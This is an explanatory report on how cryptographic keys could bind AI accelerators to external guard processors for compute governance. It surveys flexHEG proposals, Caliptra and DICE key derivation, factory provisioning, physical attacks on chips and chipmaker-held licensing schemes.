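# Key provisioning and pairing between AI accelerators and external security processors

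## Why an external guard processor needs keys

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs for data centers. An accelerator receives programs, data and model weights over links from a host computer and other accelerators, and sends its results over the same links. Some proposals for governing AI would put a second, much smaller chip, called a guard processor or guard, on those links to record what the accelerator does or to block work that breaks an agreed rule. If the accelerator exchanged data only over an encrypted link, and only its guard held the matching keys, nobody could use the accelerator without the guard.

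An external guard processor depends on both provisioning and pairing. Provisioning puts keys into the devices, together with proof of whose keys they are. Pairing makes an accelerator and a guard accept each other and reject any unapproved device at the other end of the link. No publicly known data center runs such a system, and the published designs contain little about pairing.

### The guard and the ways around it

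Most of the design work goes under the name flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with two parts. The guard, which the paper calls a guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and the rest of the world and has access to everything that passes in or out. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and the accelerator's memory. If someone tries to open it, a detection circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs the device's claims. The circuit can also burn out microscopic fuses so the accelerator never runs again. An owner could use such a device to prove, for example, that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the details.

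In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the hardware volume of the same series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) call a guard on the data path an interlock. They like this approach partly because the guard can treat the accelerator as a black box. It inspects what goes in and comes out, which reduces the need to trust the accelerator's internals or get its designer to disclose them. They favor placing the interlock in the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider data-center network, because another manufacturer can supply a replacement controller.

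All this assumes that all of the accelerator's traffic passes through the guard. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink (Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators) and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the route to the wider network. A guard in the network controller sits on the slowest of these links. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators exchange data through NVLink switches, and none of that data has to pass through the network controller. Unless the switches also have guards, or a single enclosure surrounds the whole rack, the 72 chips could work together without their traffic passing through a guard. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise requires network taps,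 which intercept a data center's traffic, to catch all or almost all of it.

A cruder way to bypass the guard is to unscrew its card and install an ordinary one, which works just as well with an unmodified accelerator. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that retrofitted guards may be easier to decouple than built-in ones, and that someone could divert accelerators from the supply chain before the guard is attached. Their remedy is an enclosure that physically holds the accelerator and guard together. The encryption they specify starts on the guard's outer side and protects traffic between enclosures. They do not specify an encrypted link between an accelerator and its own guard.

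A keyed link of that kind therefore goes beyond the published design. If the enclosure fails, or if the guard sits outside it, cryptography might still bind the accelerator to its guard. But encryption on the guard's side alone is not enough, because an accelerator that also accepts unencrypted traffic, or sets up an encrypted session with any device that requests one, is as easy to detach as before. The accelerator must hold its own keys, use them to recognize its guard, and stay idle when connected to any other device.

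### Keys, certificates and sessions

In public-key cryptography, a device has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. The device signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. Checking the certificate requires the issuer's public key, which may have its own certificate from another issuer. This chain ends at a root key that no other issuer has certified, so everyone has to trust its holder. In attestation, the device signs a report of its identity and of the firmware (built-in, low-level code) that it runs.

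Signatures are too slow for bulk data, so two devices agree on a session key, a short-lived secret that both use to encrypt and decrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM, a common cipher that also detects altered messages, takes roughly 75 operations per byte. Encrypting an H100's full NVLink traffic would then take 900 × 10⁹ × 75, or about 7 × 10¹³, operations per second, which is about 3% of the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Encrypting PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%, and memory traffic about 11%. These order-of-magnitude estimates suggest that a keyed link is practical, though dedicated circuits would ideally do the encryption.

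Suppose accelerator A should work only with guard G. The factory has given each a private key and a certificate, and A also stores the issuer's public key and a pairing record that names G. At power-on, A sends a fresh random number. G signs it and returns it with its certificate and an attestation of its firmware. A checks the issuer's signature on the certificate and G's signature on the number. It also checks that the name on the certificate matches the pairing record and that the firmware is on a list of approved versions. G checks A the same way. The two then agree on a session key, and A ignores all traffic that isn't authenticated with it.

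Now the owner swaps G for an ordinary network card. The card has no certificate, so A stays idle. Replaying a recording of G's earlier answer fails because the random number is new. Using a genuine guard from another rack fails because its certificate, though valid, has the wrong name. But A's checks all pass if the owner installs a card that enforces no rules and holds either a copy of G's private key or a second certificate in G's name from a dishonest issuer.

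The owner might also attack the pairing check rather than the keys. Many chips protect their firmware with Secure Boot, which runs only code that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack on Secure Boot, in which the attacker disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, so that unsigned code can run. On an accelerator without defenses against this, the owner could load firmware that skips the pairing check. The manufacturer could do so without a physical attack, since it can sign such firmware. A keyed link moves the weak point from the cable to the accelerator and the company that signs its code. It also makes the interlock less appealing, because the interlock now needs help from the manufacturer of the black box.

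Petrie and Aarne consider a design close to a keyed accelerator, in which a key derived from the physical properties of the enclosure decrypts firmware that the accelerator needs to run. Breaking the enclosure destroys the key. They object that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps through a single rogue employee of the manufacturer, to unlock every device. The same objection applies to any pairing secret that many accelerators share, so each chip needs its own secret.

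They do describe a key exchange among guards step by step. The operator declares which devices will send data to which. Each sending guard obtains the recipients' public keys, either from an external governance system that approves the connection or from a local table, which the accelerator manufacturer would typically supply. The guard then generates a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it to the recipients. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips at once. As a result, one compromised guard can expose or forge the traffic of every sender whose key it holds. An accelerator and its guard could probably use a simpler version with two endpoints, but somebody would still have to compile the table.

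### An adversary with the hardware in hand

Commercial products already encrypt accelerator links, but for a different purpose, confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a machine works on it so that a customer can use a computer that someone else runs. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts the NVLink fabric and every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so customers can verify their protection cryptographically instead of relying on a contract with the cloud provider. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces hardware support for confidential computing in Nvidia's GPUs back to the Hopper generation. It notes that users can turn this support on without changing their application code, but that security researchers trying to understand it encounter proprietary components and undocumented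 functions.

In that setting, the owner of the data wants the encryption to hold, whereas the owner of a guarded accelerator may want it to fail. In the talk *flexHEG*, David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the concept, says the owner should be able to count on confidentiality (nobody reads the data) and integrity (nobody alters it). The governing authority should be able to restrict availability, meaning which computations will run, "regardless of what the owner tries to do", even if foreign governments secretly help the owner. Dalrymple also wants the authority to have no hidden way to shut down a machine outside openly disclosed policies.

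Confidential computing differs only partly from this case, since cloud hardware is supposed to keep customer data private even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machine. In 2025, however, Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia's version did not claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The Hacker News (2026) reported on DDRop, an attack that works against Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, whose memory encryption does not guarantee freshness, meaning that the data read back is the latest version. A guard's keys would have to withstand attacks by an owner with time, tools and many identical chips to practice on.

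How much they would have to survive depends on who that owner is. In one of several cases Petrie and Aarne consider, domestic oversight, the adversary is a company that cheats only if it expects to escape notice. It can tell only a few trusted employees because it fears whistleblowers, and if inspections are random, it must limit visible tampering to a few devices that it can report as lost. A handful of detached accelerators would matter little in this case, but a firmware flaw that skips the pairing check and looks like an honest mistake would matter much more.

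In treaty verification, the adversary is a state, which still acts in secret but may have hundreds of specialists. It may also have helped design or manufacture the guard. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an interlock built with an electrical coupling flaw that its designers can exploit later. The factory and the key issuer therefore come under suspicion along with the owner.

When keys are used to enforce a treaty, a state may break its commitments openly, in which case an enclosure that merely shows tampering no longer deters it. The state can also put thousands of experts to work on the devices and repeat a successful attack across its whole fleet. But Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing data might require compromising one device, while escaping a licensing rule might require compromising thousands or millions. A key that takes a laboratory a week to extract from each chip could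 therefore be worth having, even if the laboratory always succeeds. Stealing the issuer's key would eliminate that advantage at once. Petrie and Aarne also warn that states might plant backdoors to sabotage one another's accelerators, and a mechanism that can idle a chip is an obvious place for one.

### From the 2024 memo to the first components

The proposal appeared in August 2024 as a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. One line of the memo describes the interlock, which requires executable instructions to pass through the compliance processor before they load into the accelerator. The memo has two central requirements. There must be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware.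 The memo treats the security of the assembly chain, where any factory pairing would take place, as out of scope. Its backers hoped to show compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, came out the same month. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned the three-part series that followed in April 2025. Its volume on relations between states is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). By then the goals had become more modest. Dalrymple's original device would enforce a multilateral ruleset flawlessly and by itself, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions would in practice need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations.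 Such a registry could easily also record which accelerator belongs with which guard.

So far, only separate parts exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but it is a sensor beside the accelerator, not an interlock. Recruiting for the company TamperSec on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes its product as a secure physical enclosure for AI hardware. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford expects to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems over time. As described, none of these uses keys to tie an accelerator to a guard processor.

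Some researchers would rather avoid a jointly trusted chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that would compute hashes (short digital fingerprints) of all traffic between a data center and the outside world, with passive optical splitters that let the operator check exactly what the inspector receives. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single verification technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who might alter the doping of a chip's transistors or substitute a die inside its package. Nobody can patch such flaws after deployment. Their gateway, too, is only a specification so far, though they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work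 from leaving the data center and does not directly prevent the work, so anyone who wants to switch an accelerator off still has to trust some chip inside.

### Root, pairing and change

Those who would still build a guard disagree first about who should hold the root. The chipmaker is the convenient choice because, as Petrie and Aarne note, Nvidia already supports local key tables for checking attestations on offline machines. For use between states, they propose that each party monitoring the guards' manufacture publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. A governance authority could also hold the root, alone or with its power split among several signers.

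The timing of the pairing is also disputed. A factory can pair the two chips before anyone can divert one, but this favors guards built in from the start. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with such guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others at the frontier of AI development. Retrofits are faster, but they require pairing the chips in the field, possibly in the owner's building.

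Because hardware fails, a pairing scheme must also specify who can change an existing pairing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. If nobody can change a pairing, a working accelerator becomes unusable when its guard fails. If a technician can change it on the spot, the owner can again bypass the guard, which the keys were meant to prevent. For updates to the guard's rules, Petrie and Aarne propose threshold approval, in which at least k of n named parties must sign. Their scheme does not settle whether replacing a broken network card should also require signatures from several governments.

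## How root keys are generated, stored and certified

Before anyone can pair an accelerator with a guard, each needs an identity key, a private key that no other device has. Chips of the same model are made with identical circuits, so something else must distinguish them, usually a secret random number of a few hundred bits. The chip computes its private key and the matching public key from this number. The number can come from a generator on the chip, a machine in the factory, or small physical differences between individual pieces of hardware. Its origin determines who might have a copy, and so who could build a counterfeit guard.

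Not every accelerator has an identity key. In *SoK* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs for confidential computing on accelerators. Several, including CAGE and Honeycomb, put no attestation hardware on the accelerator and rely on the host's processor instead. They found that most of the 51 lack features essential to correct attestation. Nvidia's H100 does have an identity key, and Gu and colleagues pieced together how it works from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages.

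A better-documented example is Caliptra, an open-source block of circuitry and firmware that chipmakers can build into their own data-center chips. It is among the first parts of the chip to start at power-on, and it holds the chip's identity and records which code the chip runs. The *Caliptra* specification from CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware consortium that maintains the design, describes the factory steps in some detail.

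### Random numbers made on the chip

The factory's test equipment makes a Caliptra chip generate its own secret by setting a bit in a register while the chip is still in its manufacturing state. Caliptra's read-only code confirms the state, reads 512 bits from the chip's random number generator, passes them to the controller for a bank of fuses, and sets a second bit. The test equipment then starts burning the fuses.

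If the chip generates and stores its secret as specified, the secret never leaves the chip, so a corrupt factory worker cannot copy it. The chip's designers remain a risk because they could have built a generator whose output they can predict. The factory locks the fuses that hold the secret, so nobody can replace it later.

Root keys can also be weak because of an unintentional design flaw. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues reported such a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. The chips generated their own keys for RSA, an older type of public-key cryptography, but the library picked prime numbers of a special form. This left so few possibilities that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key alone. For a 2048-bit key, they estimated that this would take one processor about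 100 years in the worst case, but an attacker can divide the work among many machines. They had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the total might be a hundred to a thousand times higher. The chips were used in Estonian identity cards and the security modules of laptops, and many had passed formal security certification.

The error in those chips was in the step that turned random numbers into keys, not in the random number generators. Caliptra doesn't use RSA for its identity keys, so it can't have the same flaw, but a comparable error would affect every guard of a given model. An owner could then calculate each guard's private key from its certificate. Because Caliptra computes the identity key in read-only code, no update could repair such an error in chips already in use.

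The draft of Caliptra 2.1 adds an option to combine the on-chip generator's output with a number supplied by the factory. If the chip combines them properly, an attacker needs to know both to work out the result. This protects against either a weak generator or a leak from the factory, though it would not have prevented ROCA.

### Secrets supplied by the factory

A chipmaker can also generate the number in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened computer built to hold keys, and write it into the chip. The HSM may have a better generator, and engineers can examine one machine more easily than thousands of finished processors. But the secret then exists outside the chip, at least briefly, so the HSM's operator or anyone who controls the equipment between the HSM and the fuses could keep a copy. CHIPS Alliance advises chipmakers to consider whether that equipment could put the same secret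 into several devices or leak the secrets it handles. If an intruder had access to the factory for a month, every chip made that month is suspect, because nobody can tell by examining a chip whether a copy of its secret exists.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run a program in a protected region that the rest of the computer can't read. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes two secrets stored in the fuses of each SGX processor. Intel's key generation facility creates the provisioning secret, and Intel keeps a copy in a database so that its servers can later verify that a processor is genuine and issue it an attestation key. The processor itself generates the seal secret, which Intel does not know.

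The seal secret protects data that programs encrypt for storage, even from Intel. But someone who stole the provisioning database could probably enroll software as if it were a real processor. Intel cannot replace the provisioning secret in the fuses, but patching the processor's security firmware produces new derived keys, because the derivation includes the firmware version.

A factory database of this kind would be a serious liability for guards, because anyone who held it could imitate any guard in the fleet without touching the hardware. Checking the pairing records would not reveal the imitations, since they would have the right names and keys.

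### Keys from physical variation

A device with a physically unclonable function (PUF) computes its key by measuring some random feature of its own hardware, so it doesn't store the secret. A common type uses cells of static memory (SRAM), each of which tends to settle on a particular value, 0 or 1, at power-on because of tiny manufacturing differences. The enclosure-derived key that Petrie and Aarne consider comes from a larger-scale PUF. This PUF needs no battery and could be based, for example, on the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall.

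They also say that generating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The enclosure might therefore still need active sensors, and probably a battery to keep them running when someone cuts the power.

The secret is also well hidden only while the device isn't using it. Whenever the device recreates the key, the measurements pass through internal wires and registers, where an attacker with laboratory equipment could read them. A "strong" PUF has enough randomness to produce many different keys, so it need not expose the same information repeatedly. But Petrie and Aarne note that only one particular key can decrypt the data stored on a device, so the device must recreate that key repeatedly. The same is true of an identity key, which has to match its certificate. Petrie and Aarne prefer to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires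 without first destroying the PUF.

An enclosure around an accelerator would have to produce exactly the same key whether hot or cold, which is difficult in practice because a working chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

A PUF's secret comes from the device itself, not from a factory machine, but the device is still at the factory when it first computes the key, and a dishonest factory might record the key then. Nobody can later change the key if the PUF is in the silicon. If the PUF is in the enclosure, replacing a damaged enclosure also gives the device a new identity, which an issuer must certify and someone must add to the pairing record.

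Physical variation can also identify a chip without any secret. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a program that measures small timing differences in a GPU's memory system and combines them with evidence of where the machine is on the network. It needs no key from Nvidia and runs on consumer cards with ordinary user privileges. An inspector might use such a fingerprint to detect a swapped accelerator. But a timing pattern can't be used to sign a challenge or agree on a session key, so it can't bind the accelerator to its external security processor.

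### Keys that depend on the firmware

A key computed only from a fixed secret identifies a chip but reveals nothing about the firmware it is running. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, makes the device's keys depend on both. Caliptra follows it. In simplified form, with S for a secret derived from the number in the fuses and H for a keyed hash function, the chip computes:

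C₁ = H(S, hash of the first-stage firmware and security settings)

C₂ = H(C₁, hash of the main firmware)

At power-on, Caliptra's read-only code calculates C₁, derives a signing key from it and signs a certificate for that key. It then gives C₁ to the first-stage firmware, which calculates C₂ and makes and certifies a second key in the same way. The first stage passes on C₂ but not C₁. Because H cannot be reversed, later code cannot recover the secrets of earlier stages. The security settings in the formula show whether someone has opened the chip's debugging functions, so a guard has different keys in debug mode than in normal operation.

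Suppose the owner of guard G changes one line of its main firmware so that it no longer enforces a rule, and manages to run the altered version. The firmware's hash changes, so C₂ and the signing key change too, and the new certificate contains the new hash. That hash isn't on accelerator A's list of approved versions, so A stays idle.

A legitimate update changes the key in the same way, so if the pairing record names the key derived from the main firmware, every update breaks the pairing until someone amends the record. If the record names the identity key instead, the pairing survives updates, but A must check the firmware hashes against a list of approved firmware at every start, and someone must keep that list current. Naming the identity key seems more practical, because one list can serve a whole fleet, while each pair needs its own pairing record.

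Nvidia's products use the same kind of derivation. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 derives its attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* documents the layers in BlueField-3, a programmable network processor. One BlueField-3 certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable code, and another contains a hash of the runtime firmware. Petrie and Aarne's preferred guard is a network controller, so much of the identity system it would need already exists in commercial hardware.

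DICE limits the damage from a firmware flaw, because an attacker who steals C₂ from a flawed version has a key that no longer matches after the next update. But it does not protect against theft of the device secret, S. Anyone with S and a copy of the firmware can calculate every key that depends on them. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that an attacker with Caliptra's device secret could create an entire false set of keys and certificates for that device.

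### Fuses, antifuses and erasable memory

All of these methods except PUFs must store the secret somewhere. Caliptra, SGX and Nvidia's H100 use fuses, microscopic links that a factory can burn only once. Fuses keep their contents without power, and locking them prevents later software from writing a different secret. But permanent storage can also give an attacker time to extract the secret. CHIPS Alliance lists physical analysis of the fuses as an expert-level attack and recommends shielding them.

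As a second defense, Caliptra stores the secret in encrypted form. The decryption key is part of the circuit design and is shared by a whole class of chips. An attacker would have to recover that key once and then read the fuses of each chip separately. Costan and Devadas describe a similar key built into the circuitry of SGX processors, which makes reading the fuses harder but not impossible.

Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts out disconnected, and a high voltage connects it permanently. Antifuses can store a key, though Petrie and Aarne propose them for another purpose, spreading thousands or millions through an accelerator so that a tamper alarm could permanently disable the chip. The state of an antifuse is generally harder to see under a microscope than that of a burned fuse link. Neither can return to its original state, so both limit key replacement in the same way.

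Memory that needs power to keep its contents is easier to wipe. A tamper circuit can clear it almost at once, as the flexHEG design requires, and an authorized party can later write a new key into it. If its battery runs out, however, the device loses its identity just as it would after an attack. Petrie and Aarne count four security devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well the current ones would resist an attack by a state.

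A chip can also destroy a fused secret. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a chip can enter a final "scrap" state from any stage of its life without a password, and its hardware then erases the secrets in its fuses. This seems a reasonable compromise for a guard, since an owner who sent the command would get a useless guard rather than a copy of its key. But the erasure works by burning fuses, which requires a raised voltage, so an attacker who controls the power supply may be able to prevent it.

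### From signing request to signed chain

A new public key is of little use until an issuer certifies it. The provisioning guide sets out the following sequence for a Caliptra chip:

1. The tester takes a blank chip, checks that it works, and writes the password-like tokens that control its later stages.
2. The tester moves the chip into its manufacturing state and writes the device secret, along with hashes of the keys that may sign its firmware.
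3. Caliptra computes the identity key pair and produces a certificate signing request, which contains the public key. It attaches a tag, computed with a secret key that the factory's HSM can check.
4. The tester forwards the request and the tag to the HSM on an isolated network.
5. The HSM checks the tag and signs the certificate.
6. The tester stores the certificate, on the chip or elsewhere, and moves the chip into its production state. The chip cannot return to an earlier stage.

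The tag closes a gap in Caliptra 1.0 that let an intruder between the chip and the HSM submit a signing request for their own key and receive a genuine certificate. The intruder could then put that certified identity into any card, even though the real chip's secret stayed safe in its fuses. Generating keys on the chip does not prevent this attack. The tag helps only as long as its key stays secret, and CHIPS Alliance offers the whole sequence as guidance, which a chipmaker can ignore and still use the Caliptra name.

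The factory certificate is meant to last as long as the chip. It expires on 31 December 9999, and CHIPS Alliance describes it as non-renewable. Caliptra uses two signature methods side by side, one conventional and one designed to withstand future quantum computers. The conventional signature takes 96 bytes and the quantum-resistant one takes 4,627, so the guide recommends storing them outside Caliptra's own fuses. Petrie and Aarne want guards to have quantum-resistant protection too.

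Gu and colleagues traced how verifier software on a host computer checks an H100. The verifier uses a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and identity key, and Nvidia's driver supplies the other three, for the provisioner, the GPU model and the root. Since an attacker may have altered the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It checks the signatures up to that root and confirms with an Nvidia server that every certificate is still valid. Finally, it compares the measurements in the GPU's signed 64-record report with reference values downloaded from Nvidia.

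These experiments could show which key signs what, but not whether the chip itself or a factory machine generated the secret in an H100's fuses, so outsiders have to rely on Nvidia's assurance that no copy exists.

Nvidia describes the issuers in more detail for the security modules in its switch trays. A root authority certifies an intermediate issuer at headquarters, which certifies a separate issuer at each manufacturing facility. The facility's issuer then signs the device certificates. If someone stole one facility's key, Nvidia could revoke that issuer without changing the root, but legitimate devices from that facility would then need new certificates.

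An accelerator checking its security processor in this way would also need to ensure that the processor's certificate hadn't been revoked. If all the accelerator's traffic passes through the security processor, the processor can block the revocation server's signed answer, although it can't forge one. The accelerator would therefore have to require a recent answer and stop working without it, so the chip could be used only while it had regular contact with the issuer.

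Authentication on existing GPUs is mostly one-way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases the session keys for its encrypted links only after its attestation chain validates. This assures a remote customer that the GPU is genuine, but a guarded accelerator would also need to verify that its security processor is genuine.

### Manufacturer and owner certificates

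Several issuers can certify the same public key, so a device can have certificates from both its manufacturer and its owner. Caliptra allows an owner's certificate authority to certify the factory identity key or one of the keys derived after it. A verifier that trusts the owner's authority can then follow the owner's certificate chain and ignore the manufacturer's.

Owners can also change the key itself. Caliptra reserves 256 bits of fuses for randomness that an owner adds after delivery. After a restart, the chip combines these bits with its device secret to derive a new local identity key, which the factory identity key certifies. Someone who copied the device secret before delivery can't calculate the new key without the added bits.

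The attacker's best chance is during enrollment, when they can use the copied secret to certify a false local key with the factory identity key and try to get the owner to record it. CHIPS Alliance therefore warns owners not to rely on the factory certificate alone and to protect enrollment against remote interference. After recording the genuine local key, the owner should reject any other local key that the factory key certifies, unless the device goes through enrollment again. Caliptra has no general revocation service for these keys, so CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of accepted keys or revoke a certificate higher up the chain. Owners can repeat enrollment only a limited number of times because the device has a limited number of fuses.

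These measures are meant to protect owners from their suppliers. With a guarded accelerator, the owner isn't trusted either, so the authority that approves pairings would have to run the enrollment instead of the owner. Caliptra also lets the chipmaker reserve fuses for a hash of the owner's firmware-signing key, and it then runs only firmware signed by both the vendor and the owner. If those fuses held a hash of the authority's key instead, the chipmaker would need the authority's signature to install Caliptra firmware that skips the pairing check. The company that bought the accelerator could then no longer use the fuses for its own key.

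OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, also separates the chip's "creator" from its owner. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip combines the creator's root key, a secret for that owner and a value tied to the software, then derives the owner's keys from the result. The creator writes the owner's secret into the chip when ownership changes, which gives a dishonest creator a second opportunity to keep a copy of a secret.

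OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* also describes an alternative to a conventional issuer, in which the chip signs its own certificate and verifiers look it up in a registry of known devices. The creator can then revoke devices more selectively and replace certificates in the field. Pairing would then rely on trusting the registry's keeper instead of the holder of a signing key, and the keeper could add a false guard with a single entry.

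Nvidia gives outside parties less of a role. Some of its systems include an external root of trust, a separate security chip that checks firmware at startup. Gu and colleagues describe one made by Microchip, which checks the H100's first security firmware together with read-only code on the GPU. This is probably the existing device most similar to a guard processor, although it doesn't sit on the accelerator's data links. Nvidia provisions all its external roots of trust with certificates under an Nvidia root and doesn't support attestation certificates from anyone else (Nvidia, 2026). A governance authority could still publish a signed list of the chips' public keys, but it would have to trust that Nvidia had created the keys honestly.

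### Physical attack

Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors. Vendors generally do not promise that their products will prevent sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues apply this limit to both the GPU and the Intel and AMD processor features that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on, and give opening a chip's package as an example of such an attack. They consider these attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

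Manufacturers do defend against cheaper methods. Nvidia reports that in the generations before the H100 it added countermeasures against fault injection, including the voltage attack on Secure Boot. CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra includes attackers who disturb the voltage at the pins or pour liquid nitrogen over the chip, but excludes those who remove the package lid.

If each guard has its own secret, an owner who does remove the lid must repeat the work on every guard. All the methods in the table also require trusting the issuer that certifies the resulting public key.

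| Source of the key | Who must be trusted | Effect of a factory compromise | Can anyone replace the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator on the chip | Designers of the generator and of the code that computes keys | An intruder may obtain false certificates but should not learn the secret | No |
| Factory HSM | Operators of the HSM, the line to the chip and any database of copies | An intruder may have every secret from that period | No |
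| Chip and factory numbers combined | Either the chip's designers or the factory, plus the authors of the code that combines the numbers | The secret stays safe if the on-chip generator is sound | No |
| PUF in the silicon | Designers of the measuring circuit and whoever first operates it | An intruder may record the key at first use | No |
| PUF in the enclosure | Maker and installer of the enclosure | An intruder may record the key at first use | Yes, with a new enclosure and certificate |
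| DICE layers | Everyone who had access to the device secret, and the signers of the firmware | A copied device secret gives access to all the keys derived from it | Only the keys that depend on firmware |
| Randomness added after delivery | Whoever runs the enrollment | A secret copied before delivery is no longer enough | Yes, while unused fuses remain |

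## The case for the chipmaker as holder of the root

An issuer has to certify a device's key, wherever the key comes from, and the chipmaker already does this for many accelerators. Nvidia also runs the servers that verifiers rely on, and Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to supply the guards' table of public keys. Nvidia could probably add guards to these services with modest effort, whereas a regulator or treaty body would have to build its own.

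The chipmaker also decides whether an accelerator checks for a paired security processor. Only the chipmaker can add that check to the firmware, because Secure Boot rejects code without the chipmaker's signature. Anyone who wants an accelerator keyed to a security processor therefore already has to trust the chipmaker, and giving it the root as well adds no new party who could cheat or lose a key.

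This argument for guards is an inference from how accelerators work. Its closest published support comes from plans for operating licenses, under which an accelerator stops working unless it regularly receives a signed permit.

### Operating licenses

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such licenses in January 2024 in *Secure, Governable Chips*. Every high-performance data-center AI chip would have a built-in security module that blocks the chip if its firmware is out of date or it lacks a required license. The license key would come "from the manufacturer (or a regulator)", which leaves open who should be in charge. Similar mechanisms are already widely used, as CNAS points out. Its example is the iPhone, where they keep out unauthorized applications and the manufacturer, Apple, holds the keys.

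Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed the same idea that month in the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, calling it offline licensing. They also described a "fixed set", which would confine an accelerator's fast connections to a preset group of chips. A fixed set is closer to pairing than a license is, because whoever defines the group decides which devices an accelerator will work with.

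Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, developed offline licensing into a design that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Each license is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is just under six days of continuous use at two billion cycles per second.

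When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused license and checks four things:

1. The license names this chip.
2. Its serial number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is a sensible number.
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key.

If all four checks pass, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and runs until the meter reaches zero. It then stops and looks for another license.

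The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chipmaker's signature on the firmware protects that key from alteration. The regulator's power to license a chip therefore depends on the chipmaker. If the chipmaker signed new firmware with a different public key, chips running it would reject the regulator's licenses and accept somebody else's.

Petrie would have the regulator, not the chipmaker, approve and sign each license, though the chipmaker might distribute the licenses from its existing servers. His design supports having the chipmaker hold the firmware key, but it gives the license key to the regulator.

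A pairing check could work similarly. The accelerator would check its guard's certificate, instead of a license, against an issuer's public key in the firmware. An H100 already has an identity key and can encrypt its PCIe traffic, so a firmware update might be enough for a crude version. But Nvidia built that encryption for sessions with a host processor, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much work it would take to use it with a network controller.

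### How soon a chipmaker could act

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version would take six. In the best case, the firmware could reach both new chips and those already sold within a year. He cites the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021 as a precedent, and he thinks licensing would probably be simpler because the chip would not have to tell one kind of work from another. CNAS estimated that hardware that could resist tampering would take between 18 months and four years.

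Nvidia also has experience with designs in which one chip can block another, and a guard would need a similar veto. According to an Nvidia product brief quoted by Petrie, one version of the H100 has a separate device that authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU is allowed to start from it. That device is apparently the Microchip component that Gu and colleagues describe.

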